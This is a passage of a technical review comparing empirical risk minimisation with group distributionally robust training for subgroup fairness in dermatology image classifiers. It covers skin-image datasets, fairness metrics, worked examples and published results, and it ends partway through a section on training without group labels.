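# Empirical risk minimisation versus distributionally robust training for subgroup fairness in medical imaging: the evidence from dermatology

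## Skin-image classifiers, patient subgroups and measures of fairness

A skin-image classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph of a mole, sore or patch of skin and returns a diagnosis, or a probability that the lesion is cancerous. Nearly all current ones are neural networks trained on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses. The usual training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the training photographs. That average can be low even when a small group of patients, such as people with very dark skin, gets poor diagnoses. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the worst-case error over a chosen set of possible data distributions. Its best-known form, group DRO, minimises the error for whichever subgroup has the highest error, among subgroups the developer has defined in advance. Whether DRO helps patients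 has to be tested, and the results depend a good deal on which photographs researchers used and how they measured performance.

### How a network learns to label a lesion

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Pixel values go in at one end. At the other, for a benign-or-malignant task, comes a single score *p* between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability of malignancy. Training compares that score with the known answer *y* (1 for malignant, 0 for benign) by means of a loss, usually the cross-entropy:

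loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is 0.11 for a melanoma with a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for one with a score of 0.1. After each batch of images, the training procedure calculates which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves it a little. It repeats this many thousands of times.

Few collections of skin images are large enough to train a network from scratch, so developers usually start with one already trained to classify everyday photographs. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, took such a network, replaced its last layer, and trained only about 1.07 million of its 135 million parameters on skin images. They randomly rotated, flipped and recoloured the images to make the network less sensitive to framing and lighting, and weighted the sampling so that rare conditions appeared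 about as often as common ones. The network can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss, including a ruler or bandage that happens to appear with one diagnosis in the training data (a "shortcut").

The photographs are either clinical or dermoscopic. Clinical photographs are taken with an ordinary camera or phone. Dermoscopic ones are taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin, and show pigment structures that the naked eye misses. The large cancer collections are mostly dermoscopic, whereas the best-known collections with skin-type labels are clinical. A study that trains on the cancer collections and tests on those with skin-type labels therefore changes both the kind of photograph and the patients.

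### Subgroups and subgroup shift

A subgroup is a set of patients or images that share an attribute, such as skin type, age band or sex, sometimes combined with a diagnosis (for example, malignant lesions on the darkest skin). In this literature, skin type nearly always means Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest) based on how skin reacts to sun. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, a December 2025 comparison of scales, notes that Fitzpatrick type is an imperfect stand-in for skin tone.

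Subgroup shift is a change between training and use in how common the subgroups are, or in how common a disease is within them. Suppose a network learns from a clinic where 95 of every 100 patients have light skin and 10% of lesions are malignant in every group. A second clinic has the same malignancy rates but equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. Even if the network performs as well on each group as before, its average performance can change, because each group now counts for a different share of the average. A third clinic has the original mix of skin tones but takes only referrals, and 30% of its lesions are malignant. At this higher prevalence, risk estimates that were accurate at the first clinic are too low.

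Neither change affects the images themselves. A new camera, or a set of diseases absent from training, is a third kind of change, and in practice it tends to occur with the other two.

### Four collections of skin images

*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes a set of 10,015 dermoscopic images from a Vienna hospital department and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Pathologists examined tissue from 53.3% of the lesions. The other labels are based on follow-up (a mole that had not changed over three visits or a year and a half), on two experts independently giving the same benign diagnosis, or on confocal microscopy, which images living skin at near-cellular detail. The metadata include age, sex and body site, but not skin type.

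The split between benign and malignant images depends partly on how researchers classify each diagnosis. *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of fairness methods for medical imaging (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), counts basal cell carcinoma as benign, although it is a skin cancer. By that classification, about 14% of the images in HAM10000 are malignant. Counting the 514 basal cell carcinoma images as malignant would raise the figure to nearly 20%. In *MEDFAIR*'s version of the dataset, 16.8% of images from men and 11.7% of images from women are malignant, so prevalence differs between subgroups.

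HAM10000 is also part of a much larger archive kept by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which held 549,571 public images in July 2026. Researchers mostly use the subsets ISIC released for its yearly competitions, such as the 2019 training set (25,331 images) or the 2020 one (33,126 by ISIC's count, from hospitals and institutes in Europe, the United States and Australia). According to *M-IDoL* (2026), histopathology confirmed the malignant diagnoses in the 2020 set, while the benign ones rest on expert consensus, follow-up or histopathology.

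ISIC metadata usually include age and sex. *IMA++* (2025) found each for about 95% of a subset of 14,967 ISIC images. Skin type is usually missing. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) notes its absence from the ISIC metadata and cites reviews that found few or no images of darker skin. Some individual contributions do record skin tone, such as *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina*, but the main ISIC releases lack the labels needed to run group DRO over skin types. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a meta-analysis of July 2026, observes that current models still depend heavily on HAM10000 and ISIC.

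Fitzpatrick17k, published by Groh and colleagues, provides the missing skin-type labels, but its diagnoses are less reliable. Its 16,577 clinical photographs come from two online atlases, and nobody knows whether a biopsy confirmed any given diagnosis. When a dermatologist checked 504 of the images, 69.0% clearly showed the stated condition and 3.4% were clearly mislabelled. Between two and five paid annotators judged the skin type of each image by eye. Type VI makes up about 4% of the images with a known skin type, and the share of malignant images falls from about 15% for type I to about 10% for type VI.

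That leaves roughly 61 malignant images of type VI skin. A random tenth of the collection held back for testing would contain about six. Of the 16,577 images, 12,080 show conditions that are not growths, mostly inflammatory ones, and MEDFAIR labels these "benign". Telling a rash from a cancer is a different and often easier task than telling a harmless mole from a melanoma, so a high score on Fitzpatrick17k does not mean a classifier will do as well in a skin cancer clinic.

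Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) is small but was built much more carefully. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, gathered 656 clinical photographs of lesions that Stanford doctors had biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so every label, benign or malignant, is based on pathology. They took skin type from the notes of an in-person visit, and two dermatologists reviewed it. They then matched patients of types V–VI to patients of types I–II by diagnosis, sex, age (within ten years) and date of the photograph (within three years), relaxing the criteria when there was no strict match. This gave 208 images of types I–II, 49 of them malignant, and 207 of types V–VI, 48 of them malignant. The other 241 images, of types III–IV, were not matched. The public release contains only the image, the diagnosis and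 the skin type, as *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (January 2026) reports, so nobody outside Stanford can use it to study age or sex.

The subgroup shift from Fitzpatrick17k to DDI involves changes in both subgroup proportions and malignancy rates within subgroups. Fitzpatrick skin types V–VI rise from about 14% of the images to 32%, and the share of those images that show malignancy rises from about 10% to 23%.

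### Scoring a classifier

The most common performance measure is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model gives two malignant lesions scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three benign ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the malignant lesion has the higher score in five of the six malignant–benign pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

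To turn the program's ranking into a decision a doctor can use, somebody must choose a threshold score above which the program flags a lesion. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that score above this threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 catches one of the two cancers, giving a sensitivity of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both and raises the sensitivity to 1, but doesn't change the AUC.

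The gap between subgroups can be much larger in sensitivity than in AUC. Daneshjou and colleagues tested the network DeepDerm on DDI, using a threshold set on its original data. Its AUC was 0.61 on skin types I–II and 0.50 on types V–VI, a difference of 0.11, while its sensitivity was 0.69 and 0.23, a difference of 0.46. The difference in sensitivity is the one that matters for a patient with melanoma, but part of it may come from a badly placed threshold, which is easier to fix than a network that cannot distinguish malignant from benign lesions.

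Researchers judge fairness by computing a score separately for each subgroup. Worst-group performance is the lowest score, and the gap is the highest minus the lowest. The overall AUC cannot replace these measures. It also compares diseased patients in one group with healthy patients in another, so it is not an average of the subgroup AUCs. Where cancer is more common among older patients, a network can rank many of these pairs correctly just by recognising older skin.

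Both fairness measures are unreliable when groups are small. In a group with six malignant images, one more miss lowers sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Because the worst group is whichever one scores lowest, chance alone will produce a gap even between groups on which the model performs equally well. This spurious gap grows as a study compares more groups.

### Levelling down

A small gap and a good worst-group score are different aims, and a model can achieve the first at the expense of the second. The numbers here are invented:

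| Model | AUC, types I–II | AUC, types V–VI | Gap | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

Replacing A with B removes four-fifths of the gap, but makes diagnoses much worse for light-skinned patients and slightly worse for dark-skinned patients. Philosophers call this levelling down. Replacing A with C widens the gap a little but improves diagnoses for both groups. A developer will pick B if they rank the models by gap, and C if they rank them by worst-group AUC.

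Zong and colleagues cite work on large image networks in which methods that aimed at equality usually reached it by making the better-served group worse off, and often harmed both groups. They argue that equality is the right aim where groups compete for a fixed supply, such as intensive care beds, but that the worst-group score suits diagnosis better, since a correct diagnosis for one patient does not prevent another patient from getting one. That seems mostly right for skin cancer, but a classifier used to decide who sees a dermatologist first also affects who gets scarce appointments. Group DRO aims to improve the worst-group score, so a study that reports only the gap between groups cannot show whether it succeeded.

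When doctors use a classifier's suggestions, their average accuracy can also rise while the gap between skin tones widens. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians to diagnose photographs, first alone and then with suggestions from a network that was about equally accurate on all skin types. The suggestions raised the accuracy of both professions by more than a third, but they also widened the difference in accuracy between light and dark skin among the primary-care physicians.

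### Same-dataset and external tests

In a same-dataset test, researchers train a model on part of a collection and score it on the rest. The two parts share cameras, clinics and labelling habits, and sometimes patients. If images of one patient appear in both parts, the score overstates the model's performance. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) drew 71,035 benign and malignant images from the ISIC archive and kept 35,884 after removing multiple images of the same patient.

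An external test uses a collection of images that was not used in training. The ISIC archive includes HAM10000, so training a model on one and testing it on the other is an external test only if the overlapping images are removed. Scores generally fall on images less like the training data. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, an October 2026 review, reports that the best model in the 2019 ISIC competition had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) of 82.0% on images similar to its training data and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety of clinical practice. A fall of that size can outweigh any difference between training methods, and a method that narrows a gap between subgroups on held-out images may not narrow it on images from other sources.

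### How large is the skin-tone gap?

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies published up to October 2025, provides the most recent pooled estimate. Across the six studies that reported results by skin tone, the pooled AUC was 0.89 for skin types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI.

The figure of 0.07 is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. The comparison was exploratory, with no correction for the number of subgroups examined. At least two of the six studies used proxies for skin type, and the review allowed skin type to be inferred from geography. It assigned Taiwan to types III–IV, which straddle the dividing line between the two groups. The review also included one study in the pooled skin-tone analysis although another of its tables lists that study as reporting only accuracy. Most worryingly,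 Tjiu and Lu describe the DDI study as having 1,850 images and an AUC of 0.90, whereas Daneshjou and colleagues report 656 images and AUCs between 0.56 and 0.67.

The evidence is stronger for the direction of the gap than for its size. On DDI's matched images, all three networks did worse on skin types V–VI than on types I–II, by 0.09 to 0.15 in AUC. These differences should be larger than the pooled one because they compare only the two ends of the scale.

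## Why minimising average error can underserve a small group

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training photographs, 950 of light skin and 50 of dark skin, and must choose between two classifiers. Classifier A gets 5% of the light-skin images wrong and 40% of the dark-skin ones. Classifier B gets 8% and 12% wrong. ERM selects A, because A's average error is 6.75% and B's is 8.2%.

### The average as a weighted sum

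The "risk" in empirical risk minimisation is the expected loss on the patients a classifier will eventually serve. Nobody can calculate it without seeing all those patients, so training minimises the average loss over the *n* images at hand:

R(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the classifier, *x*ᵢ is an image and *y*ᵢ is its diagnosis. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, stress that this substitution assumes future patients come from the same population as those in the training images.

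The formula doesn't mention groups. But if we sort the images by group, with *n*₉ images in group *g* and an average loss of R₉ within it, the same quantity becomes

R(*f*) = Σ₉ (*n*₉/*n*) R₉(*f*)

where the subscript ₉ stands for the group *g*. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the risk for a whole population in the same way. Each group's loss counts in proportion to its share of the images, and this is where a small group loses its influence. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the example works out as follows:

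- A: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%
- B: 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 12% = 8.2%

In the average, one percentage point of error on light skin counts as much as 19 points on dark skin. Replacing model A with model B lowers error on dark skin by 28 points, which offsets an increase of only about 1.5 points on light skin. B raises error on light skin by 3 points, so A has the lower average error.

The choice looks different at a clinic with other patients:

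| Share of patients with dark skin | Average error, A | Average error, B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.75% | 8.2% |
| 9.7% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 10% |

The two models tie on average error when the small group makes up about 9.7% of the images, which is not far from its share of the training set. With these error rates, ERM would select B if the small group were as common as types V–VI in Fitzpatrick17k (about 14%), but A if it were as rare as type VI alone (about 4%). Counting each dark-skin image slightly more than twice would also make ERM select B, and balancing the groups would count each one 19 times. An objective based only on error in the worst-served group would select B whatever the shares, because that error is 12% under B and 40% under A.

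Worst-group training can lower accuracy for the majority by much more than 3 points. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) reproduces a synthetic example in which average-risk training correctly classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while worst-group training correctly classifies 83% and 82%.

### Other reasons for a gap

The example takes the error rates as given and considers only one cause of the gap between groups, which is that the small group gets too little weight. Real gaps have several causes, and a new training objective can address only some of them. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the error that remains, relative to the best possible prediction, after averaging over many possible training sets. Variance is the error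 that comes from using one particular training set. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction. Training can change the bias and variance, but not the noise.

Giving a small group too little weight causes bias. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates this with university admissions. Students in the majority have tutors for the entrance exam and report only their best score, while students in the minority do neither, so the same score means different things in the two groups. If one rule cannot fit both groups, minimising the average error will fit it to the majority. A new objective can correct this directly, because the weights are part of the objective. The correction raises the error for the majority, as it does for light-skinned patients when B replaces A.

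Having too few examples is a different problem, although it usually affects the same groups. If 10% of lesions are malignant, the 50 dark-skin images contain five cancers. Giving each image 19 times the weight makes those five cancers count as much as 95, but the network still trains on only five examples of cancer on dark skin. Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as the sum of a term that shrinks with the number of images from that group, a term that shrinks with the total number of images, and a constant. They fitted this model to ISIC images, using 1 minus the AUC as the error. For patients aged 55 and over, images of younger patients made almost no difference, and halving the error would take about 32 times as many images of older patients. Images of older patients did reduce the error for younger ones. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading such estimates too literally.

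Their model also implies that achieving the lowest average error can require over-representing a small group in the training data. Suppose both groups are equally hard to learn and the group-specific error falls with the square root of the number of images. If 5% of patients have dark skin, the best set of 1,000 training images would include about 120 of dark skin, rather than the 50 that would match the population, because an extra image reduces error more in a group with few images. In their experiments, methods that give more weight to small groups helped most where a group was very scarce, but less than a better mix of training images would have, so changing the objective is at best a partial remedy for scarcity.

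A model can lower its average error by learning a shortcut that works for most patients but fails for a small group. Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, describe one in ISIC, where bandages appear in benign images but not in malignant ones. A network that treats a bandage as a sign of a benign lesion lowers its average loss but misses bandaged melanomas. A different training objective can discourage this in principle, but the training data must contain some bandaged melanomas to upweight, and the developer must group the images by bandage and diagnosis. If bandages are equally common on light and dark skin, a comparison by skin type may not reveal the problem.

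Disease prevalence can also differ between groups, as it does between skin types in Fitzpatrick17k. If a lesion's appearance is five times as common among malignant lesions as among benign ones, Bayes' rule gives it a 47% probability of malignancy on type I skin, where the prevalence is 15%, and 36% on type VI skin, where it is 10%. A network that can recognise skin type lowers its loss by learning this difference. With a threshold of 0.4, it would flag the lesion on type I skin but not on type VI.

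Whether a model should use a difference in prevalence between groups depends on what causes the difference. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two cases. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model should use it. In a skin-lesion dataset, however, unequal access to dermatologists has distorted the prevalence in each racial group. ERM is appropriate in the first case but gives wrong risk estimates in the second. Weighting or resampling can correct those estimates, but only if somebody knows the true prevalence. The images alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases, because both can produce identical data.

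Labels may be less reliable for one group. Random errors slow learning, and in the test data they also make a classifier look worse than it is. If a tenth of the dark-skin test labels were wrong at random, B's true error of 12% would appear as 19.6%. Systematic errors do more harm. If doctors often recorded melanomas on dark skin as benign, a network can learn to make the same mistake, which will be scored as correct in a test with the same faulty labels. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, call for better labels and expert investigation here. A new objective cannot distinguish wrong labels from difficult cases, and it may do harm by giving more weight to a group whose loss is high only because its labels are wrong.

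Faulty labels in one group seem to do more damage when a network can easily tell the groups apart. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) deliberately relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, then tested the trained networks on correct labels. They found no significant loss of accuracy for skin type in Fitzpatrick17k, or for age or sex in HAM10000. They attribute this to the network using one rule for both groups when it cannot separate them well, so that the correct labels in one group compensate for the wrong labels in the other. In chest X-rays, where the groups were easier to tell apart, the mislabelled group's accuracy fell more.

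Finally, some patients may be harder to diagnose from an image. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast tissue, which partly hides the lungs in women's chest X-rays. A lesion that stands out less against dark skin would be a similar case. No training objective can recover information that the photograph lacks. Chen and colleagues prove that such a gap will remain unless the developer adds information or accepts worse predictions than the model could make, which usually means levelling down. The useful remedy is another measurement, such as a dermoscopic image. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) adds that even the best possible predictor will generally score differently across groups, so a gap is not in itself evidence of bad training.

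### Does a flexible network have to choose?

A good objection to the example is that a modern network, with millions of parameters, can detect how dark the skin is, so it could treat light skin as A does and dark skin as B does. Its errors would then be 5% on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and its average error would be 5.35%, lower than that of either A or B. ERM would select this third classifier without a new objective.

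Jones and Glocker give a formula that shows when this is possible. For an image *x*, a diagnosis *y* and groups *a*,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₐ *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) *p*(*a* | *x*)

The last factor is the probability, given the image, that the patient belongs to group *a*. Suppose a certain appearance means a 20% risk of cancer in the majority and a 60% risk in the minority. If the network can infer the group from the image, it can give a minority patient the correct 60%. If it can't, its best prediction for a 95-to-5 mix is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 22%, which is almost right for the majority and far too low for the minority.

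Skin images only partly reveal which group a patient belongs to. Jones and Glocker trained networks to predict the group and reached an AUC of 0.89 for skin types I–III against IV–VI in Fitzpatrick17k. In HAM10000, the AUC was 0.80 for age (under 60 against 60 and over) and 0.72 for sex, compared with at least 0.98 for sex in chest X-rays. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers may need to supply the attribute as an extra input when the image doesn't reveal the group.

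The network often doesn't need information about the patient's group. Pfohl and colleagues point out that if a given image carries the same risk whoever the patient is, one predictor is best for everybody. A trade-off between groups is therefore unavoidable only if the network is too inflexible to fit both, or if the same image implies different risks in different groups and doesn't show which group the patient belongs to. For skin type, neither seems likely to be the usual situation.

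Some evidence for the objection comes from outside imaging. Dockès and colleagues trained models on data from 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who smoked, then tested them on a group with a different mix of ages. Giving more weight to the ages common in the test group helped a simple linear model but made a more flexible model worse, apparently because the flexible model already fitted both young and old, and the weights only made its estimates less stable.

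But even when a network could represent the third classifier, training may not produce it. Petersen and colleagues discuss a chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues that used highly flexible networks and images that clearly reveal a patient's sex. When one sex was in the minority, the networks still did significantly worse on that sex than networks trained on it alone.

One reason is the training procedure, in which each step aims to reduce the average loss, so the majority dominates the early steps. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, took everyday photographs in ten classes, cut one class to 50 images and kept 45,000 across the other nine. For about 60 passes through the data, an 18-layer network got almost none of the 50 right. It took nearly four times as long to reach 90% accuracy on the small class as to reach 90% overall, and a 101-layer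 network still took about two and a half times as long. The minority here was a class of object, which is a harsher test than a group of patients who share their diagnoses with the majority. Even so, a developer who stops training once the average looks good may end up with something like A.

Another reason is regularisation, the common practice of penalising large parameters so that a network doesn't memorise its training data. *Proxy Fairness* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2018) notes that shrinking a parameter that helps only a rare group barely raises the average loss, so the penalty can harm that group most.

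Without such restraints, a large network can usually learn every training image, as *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) observes. Both groups' training errors then fall to zero, as does their weighted sum, whatever the weights, so the conflict between A and B disappears from the training data. If the network still errs on 40% of *new* dark-skinned patients, it is probably because 50 images were too few to learn from, or because the labels or images are poor. Improving results for those patients need not then worsen them for anyone else. In a study of Alzheimer's disease by Petersen and colleagues, raising the share of women among a fixed number of brain scans slightly improved results for both women and men.

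A developer can partly separate these explanations by experiment. One test is to keep the 950 light-skin images and add more images of dark skin. If the error on new dark-skinned patients falls and the error on light-skinned ones stays near 5%, the problem was lack of data. Another test is to train a larger network on the original images. If it improves results for both groups, the original network was too rigid. If the error on dark skin hardly changes in either test, Petersen and colleagues would have the developer check the labels and whether the photographs contain enough information for a diagnosis.

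## How group DRO works and when theory says it cannot help

Group DRO uses the same group losses as ERM, but it minimises the largest of them instead of their weighted sum:

minimise over *f*: max₉ R₉(*f*)

As before, *f* is the classifier and *R*<sub>*g*</sub> is the average loss in group *g*. The objective does not include the number of images in each group, so group DRO selects classifier B over A no matter how few of the images show dark skin.

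### The guarantee and what it leaves out

The set of distributions over which group DRO takes the worst case contains every mixture of the training groups: all light skin, all dark skin, and any blend of the two. If *q*₉ is the share of group *g* in a mixture, the expected loss on that mixture is Σ₉ *q*₉R₉(*f*). A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the mixture consists entirely of the worst group. Therefore

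max over mixtures *q* of Σ₉ *q*₉R₉(*f*) = max₉ R₉(*f*)

At any clinic whose patients are a mixture of the training groups, a classifier's expected loss is no higher than its loss in the worst group. Classifier B's expected error rate is therefore at most 12%, whether 1% or 99% of the patients have dark skin. The same reasoning applies to any classifier, but the limit for A is 40%. Group DRO tries to make this limit as low as possible.

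The guarantee assumes that the distribution of images within each group stays the same and only the group proportions change. A new camera or a disease absent from training breaks this assumption. A change in cancer prevalence can also break it, depending on how the developer defines the groups. If the groups are light skin and dark skin, no mixture of them can raise the share of malignant lesions among dark-skinned patients. Splitting each skin type into benign and malignant gives four groups whose mixtures cover any malignancy rate in either skin type, but it also makes the groups smaller. Fitzpatrick17k, for example, has roughly 61 malignant images of type VI skin.

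The guarantee also concerns the loss on new patients, whereas training optimises only the loss on the training images. The guarantee is for cross-entropy loss, which depends both on how well the scores rank lesions and on how closely they match the true probabilities. A lower worst-group loss therefore doesn't always mean a higher worst-group AUC.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, extend the objective to limited changes within each group. For each group, they consider distributions close to the training data, where distance is how far the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. They minimise the worst loss over these distributions and their mixtures. In practice, their algorithm shifts each training example slightly in the direction that raises its loss, penalises large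 shifts, and calculates the group losses from the shifted examples. They prove that the algorithm converges under standard assumptions and test it on financial data with a small network. It is unclear whether this would help with photographs, since small changes to pixel values are probably a poor model of how photographs from a new clinic would differ.

### One step of the algorithm

Calculating every group's loss on the full training set before each change to the network would be slow. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that keeps a weight for each group and updates it as training proceeds. Each step has four parts:

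1. Draw a group at random, with equal probability for every group, and then draw an image from that group.
2. Calculate the loss on the image, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the network's parameters to lower the loss on the image, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

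Suppose light and dark skin both start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.5, which is larger than developers normally use but makes the change easy to see. The first image drawn is a malignant lesion on dark skin. The network gives it a 0.30 probability of being malignant, so the loss is 1.2. Since exp(0.5 × 1.2) is 1.82, the dark-skin weight rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1.41, gives 0.65 for dark skin and 0.35 for light skin. The algorithm then scales the gradient step for this image by 0.65.

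The next draw is a malignant lesion on light skin with a score of 0.82 and a loss of 0.2. This multiplies the light-skin weight by only 1.11, and after division the weights are 0.62 for dark skin and 0.38 for light skin. If the losses stayed at 1.2 and 0.2, ten such pairs of draws would bring the dark-skin weight to 0.99. Normally the dark-skin loss falls, because the larger weight makes the network learn more from dark-skin images. The weights settle once the two losses are equal. If the dark-skin loss always stays above the light-skin loss, nearly all the weight ends up on dark skin.

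The equal-probability draw in the first part is already a form of balancing. Group DRO adds changing weights to it, so comparing group DRO only with ERM does not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of balancing.

In practice, training uses batches of images, and Sagawa and colleagues found that the algorithm added less than 5% to the running time. An earlier version trained on whichever group had the highest average loss at each step, which they found unstable in some settings. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, they prove an upper bound on the gap between the worst-group loss after *T* steps and the best possible worst-group loss. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* and grows in proportion to the number of groups. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the case for using the algorithm on them is experimental.

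### Why regularisation matters so much

When a large network fits every training image, its average training loss and its largest group training loss are both almost zero. The network is therefore nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO, even if it does badly on new patients from a small group.

Sagawa and colleagues examined this problem on three non-medical benchmarks, each with a shortcut. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds, placing 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does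 neither, and words such as "never" tend to appear in contradictions. In all three, each group is one combination of the correct answer and the shortcut feature, such as waterbirds on land.

The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group, in percent. A dash means that the study gives no figure.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: group DRO |
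|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| Strong penalty and group adjustment | – | 90.5 | – | 87.8 | – | – |

With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group, and group DRO did almost no better than ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO was 17 points ahead even though both networks fitted the training data perfectly, an exception that Sagawa and colleagues do not address in their discussion.

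The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual size for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Early stopping meant one pass through the images instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. Both methods prevent the network from fitting every training image, so the objective now affects which ones it misclassifies. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM network correctly classified 35.7% of its *training* images in the worst group, and the group DRO network 97.5%. The very low ERM scores after early stopping are consistent with Bachoc and colleagues' finding that a network learns a small class much later than the rest.

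These rows overstate group DRO's advantage, though, because strong regularisation makes ERM perform much worse than it could. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the best settings for each method separately, ERM reached 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% on the three benchmarks, and group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. The gains of 28, 41 and 11 points are still very large, but average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points.

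### Group adjustment

Even with a strong penalty, a network usually fits a small group's training images better than new images from the same group. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points higher in training than in testing, and the largest group's was only 1.0 point higher. The training loss therefore makes small groups look better served than they are. Group adjustment adds a term to each group's loss to allow for this:

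minimise over *f*: max₉ [R₉(*f*) + *C*/√*n*₉]

The adjustment adds *C*/√*n* to each group's training loss, where *n* is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant that the developer chooses. With *C* = 2, the added term is 0.06 for a group of 950 images and 0.28 for a group of 50. If the larger group's training loss is 0.40 and the smaller group's is 0.25, the adjusted losses are 0.46 and 0.53, so the algorithm keeps giving more weight to the smaller group even though its training loss is already lower. Under ERM, the term would only add a constant to the overall loss, which would not affect training.

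The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 points on CelebA. If *C* is too large, the adjustment overcompensates. With *C* = 4 on Waterbirds, the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

Developers choose *C*, the penalty and the stopping time by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set of labelled images kept out of training. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird in this set equally between land and water backgrounds, and they acknowledge that tuning would probably be noisier on a set as skewed as the training data. This could be a serious problem in dermatology, because developers with only six malignant images of type VI skin in the validation set could hardly tell whether a setting did well by chance.

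Mistakes in defining the groups seem to do less damage, at least on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, producing 64 groups. Accuracy on the original worst group was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups. This is encouraging for skin-type labels that annotators assign by eye, but CelebA has far more images to divide among 64 groups than any collection with skin-type labels.

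### Training without group labels

Most large skin image collections do not record skin type, so methods that need no group labels are appealing. One such method, CVaR DRO (after "conditional value at risk" in finance), minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training images with the highest losses. With 1,000 images and α = 5%, it trains on the 50 images with the highest losses, whichever group they come from. The average loss of any group that makes up at least 5% of the data cannot exceed the average over those 50, so reducing that average lowers the upper bound on the group's loss.

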